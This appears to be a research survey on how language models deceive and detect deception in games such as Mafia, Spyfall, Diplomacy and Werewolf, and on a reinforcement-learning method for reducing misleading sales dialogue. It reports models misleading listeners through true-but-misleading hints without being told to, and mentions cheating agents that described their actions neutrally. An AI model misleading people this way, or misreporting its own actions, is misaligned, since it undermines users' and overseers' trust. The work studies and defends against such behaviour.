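Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced the similar game of Mafia to a single decision. A mafioso kills one of two villagers, and a detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager's vote decides the game. In 14,000 games between ten models, Grok 3 Mini was the best villager, with 85.7% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the worst, with 50.6%, which is close to chance.

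In one game, Diana is the detective and announces that Bob is the mafioso. Alice, played by Claude Sonnet 4, asks Diana why she chose to investigate Bob. Bob calls Diana's claim suspiciously convenient. Alice writes that she is leaning towards believing Diana, then votes against her.

Alice's question was poor, because a mafioso posing as the detective could easily invent a reason. She could have asked Bob whether he was the detective. If Alice knew that the victim is always a villager, she could work out that either Bob or Diana had to be the detective. If Bob said no, he would give himself away. If he said yes, she would at least have two specific claims to compare.

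Costa and Vicente fit the results with a formula for p, the mafioso's chance of winning:

log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's "detection ability". Raising v from 1 to 2 cuts the mafioso's chance of winning from 27% to 12% if d is one point higher than m, but increases it from 73% to 88% if m is one point higher than d. So v measures how strongly the villager follows the more convincing speaker, which helps the villager only when that speaker is honest.

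The detective also has to share its information, since villagers can't believe what they haven't been told. GPT-5 Mini shared its information in the first round in 99.8% of its games as detective, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games.

### Asking without giving the answer away

Questions matter more in Spyfall, which *Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy et al., 2026) adapts for language models. Four of the five players know a secret place or food, and the fifth, the spy, doesn't. The players question one another, with the four trying to find the spy while the spy tries to work out the secret. Like a detective holding back evidence, the four need questions specific enough that the spy can't answer them easily, but not so specific that they give the secret away.

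Across 9,000 matches, two Gemini 2.5 models never gave the secret away explicitly. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 17.3% of its English games as a non-spy and in 37.1% of its Indonesian ones. These rates count only explicit leaks, and a question can reveal a lot without naming the secret. In the similar Chameleon game, *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that models could identify the hidden player but still lost because their responses revealed too much. Win rates alone would not have shown that the models were good at detection but bad at concealment.

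Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, tested questioning more directly. In their detective cases, a model has 25 rounds to question five suspects, some of whom obstruct it, and then names the murderer. The researchers prepared key questions for each case and tracked how many could be settled from the suspects' answers as the questioning went on.

Models often asked vague questions or repeated themselves, and they misread timelines. Across the benchmark's puzzles, their progress scores rose by 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10 but only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. Detailed instructions from people didn't help, and human players did far better. The models were from the time of GPT-4o, so current ones may ask better questions. *BALAR* (2026) uses the same detective cases and has the model look for points on which several suspects could be guilty, since settling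 one of those would reduce the number of suspects.

*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) scores yes-or-no questions by how much they narrow down a list of cities. The respondent always tells the truth, so this is the Rényi–Ulam game with no lies. A model could do very well at it without being able to handle a false answer.

An earlier dataset is closer to a police interview but tests something narrower. In *Can Deception Detection Go Deeper?*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn Chinese criminal case documents into 191 mock interrogations. The suspect knew all the facts, while the police officer's version had gaps, such as an unknown time or weapon. The researchers first used two copies of GPT-4, one for each role, but the quality dropped as the conversations went on, so they had one copy, with access to all the facts, write both the officer's questions and the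 suspect's answers.

The researchers then picked a suspicious answer from each interrogation, and eleven other models had to explain why it might be a lie. The models didn't have to find the lies themselves or clear any honest answers, so the task didn't penalize a model for being suspicious of everything. In one interrogation, a suspect says that someone "might have used" roller skates in a fight. The model explanation cites his vagueness and lack of detail, which would also fit an honest witness with a poor memory. It also cites a conflict between his answer and the case file, which is much better evidence.

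### What the proposer stands to gain

A questioner can also consider whether a player would gain by lying. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so any of them can break a promise. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL-D, a deception detector for this game. CTRL-D uses part of CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, to estimate how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

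Suppose that Italy promises France a move and asks for one in return. CTRL-D calculates three values:

- **Bait:** how much France gains by accepting instead of following its own plan, if Italy keeps its promise.
- **Switch:** how much worse off France is, having accepted, if Italy breaks its promise.
- **Edge:** how much more Italy gets from its real plan if France accepts than if France doesn't.

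In an invented example, France's position is worth 30 points if both countries keep the deal, 24 if France follows its own plan while Italy does what it promised, and 15 if France accepts and Italy betrays it. The bait is therefore 6 and the switch is 15. If the betrayal leaves Italy with 28 points when France accepts and 20 when it doesn't, the edge is 8.

A classifier combines these values with the wording of the message. The researchers trained and tested it on messages between human players who had marked their own lies. They compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 1,000 messages that included 80 lies.

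| | CTRL-D | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 95.0% | 9.5% |
| Share of lies caught | 23.8% | 55.1% |
| True messages flagged | 1 | 412 |

CTRL-D's flags have a likelihood ratio of over 200, while Llama's have a ratio of about 1.2, roughly the same as Bond and DePaulo's human judges. Llama also received a summary of the board and CICERO's prediction of the sender's moves, so the comparison isn't simply between calculating and reading. Llama relied too heavily on that prediction and called many messages lies because they didn't match it.

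The 95% precision is based on only about 20 flagged messages. On a larger dataset of games involving both people and CICERO, CTRL-D's precision was 72.7%, which is still good when perhaps one message in twenty is a lie.

CTRL-D misses most lies because it needs a specific proposal to evaluate. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposal it could analyse. It can't calculate the payoff of a false promise of friendship, for example. Its one false alarm was an offer from Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. So CTRL-D is better at detecting a temptation to deceive than an intention to do so. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest using it to warn players about suspicious offers so that they can question the sender, which seems sensible. Outside board games, though, there is rarely a program that can calculate the value of every outcome to each side.

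### Deception without an instruction to deceive

Most of these games require some players to deceive. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) also studied models that had a goal but no instruction to deceive. In one task, a model plays a seller who knows the true features of a house and tries to persuade a buyer to view it. The other tasks involve nutrition advice, charity donations and dividing up a set of items.

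Their measure, belief misalignment, compares the listener's beliefs with the truth:

misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance beforehand) / number of speaker's messages

If the house has no garage and the buyer goes from thinking there is a 50% chance of one to thinking there is a 90% chance, the distance between the buyer's belief and the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9. The distance grows by the same amount whether the seller lied about the garage or only hinted at one, so the measure also catches statements that are true but misleading. It correlated better with human ratings of deception (0.79) than a count of false statements did (0.61).

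The measure doesn't require intent to deceive, so it also counts honest mistakes. Another model estimates what the listener believes, and the listener isn't told to be suspicious. The published scores run from 0 to 1, although the raw measure is negative when the listener ends up closer to the truth. If the scores were rescaled linearly, 0.5 would mean "no effect", so they are safer for comparing models than for judging how often the models mislead people.

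Abdulhai and colleagues report deceptive behaviour in about 26% of turns under ordinary prompts. Instruction tuning, extra training that makes a model follow requests and behave well, had mixed effects. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on the house task from 0.20 to 0.67 but lowered the 8B version's score on nutrition advice from 0.44 to 0.13.

They then trained the 8B model on the house task by multi-turn reinforcement learning, rewarding it at the end of each conversation according to how little it had misled the buyer. Waiting until the end makes sense because a false impression can build up over several answers, none of which is clearly false. The trained model scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a reduction of 77.6%.

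But its task success score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues reduced misalignment less, to 0.25, but kept the task success score at 0.52. Both results come from the house task alone, so they don't show what the trained model would do if a suspicious buyer cross-examined it, or in a job where misleading someone brought a much larger reward.

The way models deceive in games may carry over reasonably well to other tasks. The *Among Us* impostors were vague instead of lying outright, and many of the cheating agents similarly described what they had done in neutral terms. But the models and tasks differed, so the similarity is only suggestive.

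Detection probably carries over less well. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) studied 12-player games of Werewolf in Chinese. Five judges could tell the two sides apart better than chance, but the study didn't find a signal specific to deception. Giving a model a wolf's identity and goals changed its language even when the public conversation was the same. A detector trained on such games might therefore learn how models write when a prompt says they are wolves, and an agent that cheats on its own has no such prompt. Cooney and colleagues' detectors had a similar problem going from instructed lies to trained secrets.

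Players also know roughly how many enemies they have. In *WOLF*, two of the eight players are werewolves. If deceptive AI agents are much rarer than that in ordinary use, a larger share of an equally accurate detector's flags will be false alarms.

The skill of asking good questions may carry over best from these games to other settings, since covering the important points without giving away the answer is useful whatever the respondent's reason for lying. Researchers could test this by training a model to ask questions in these games and then having it interview the models with planted secrets, whose prompts don't tell them to lie.
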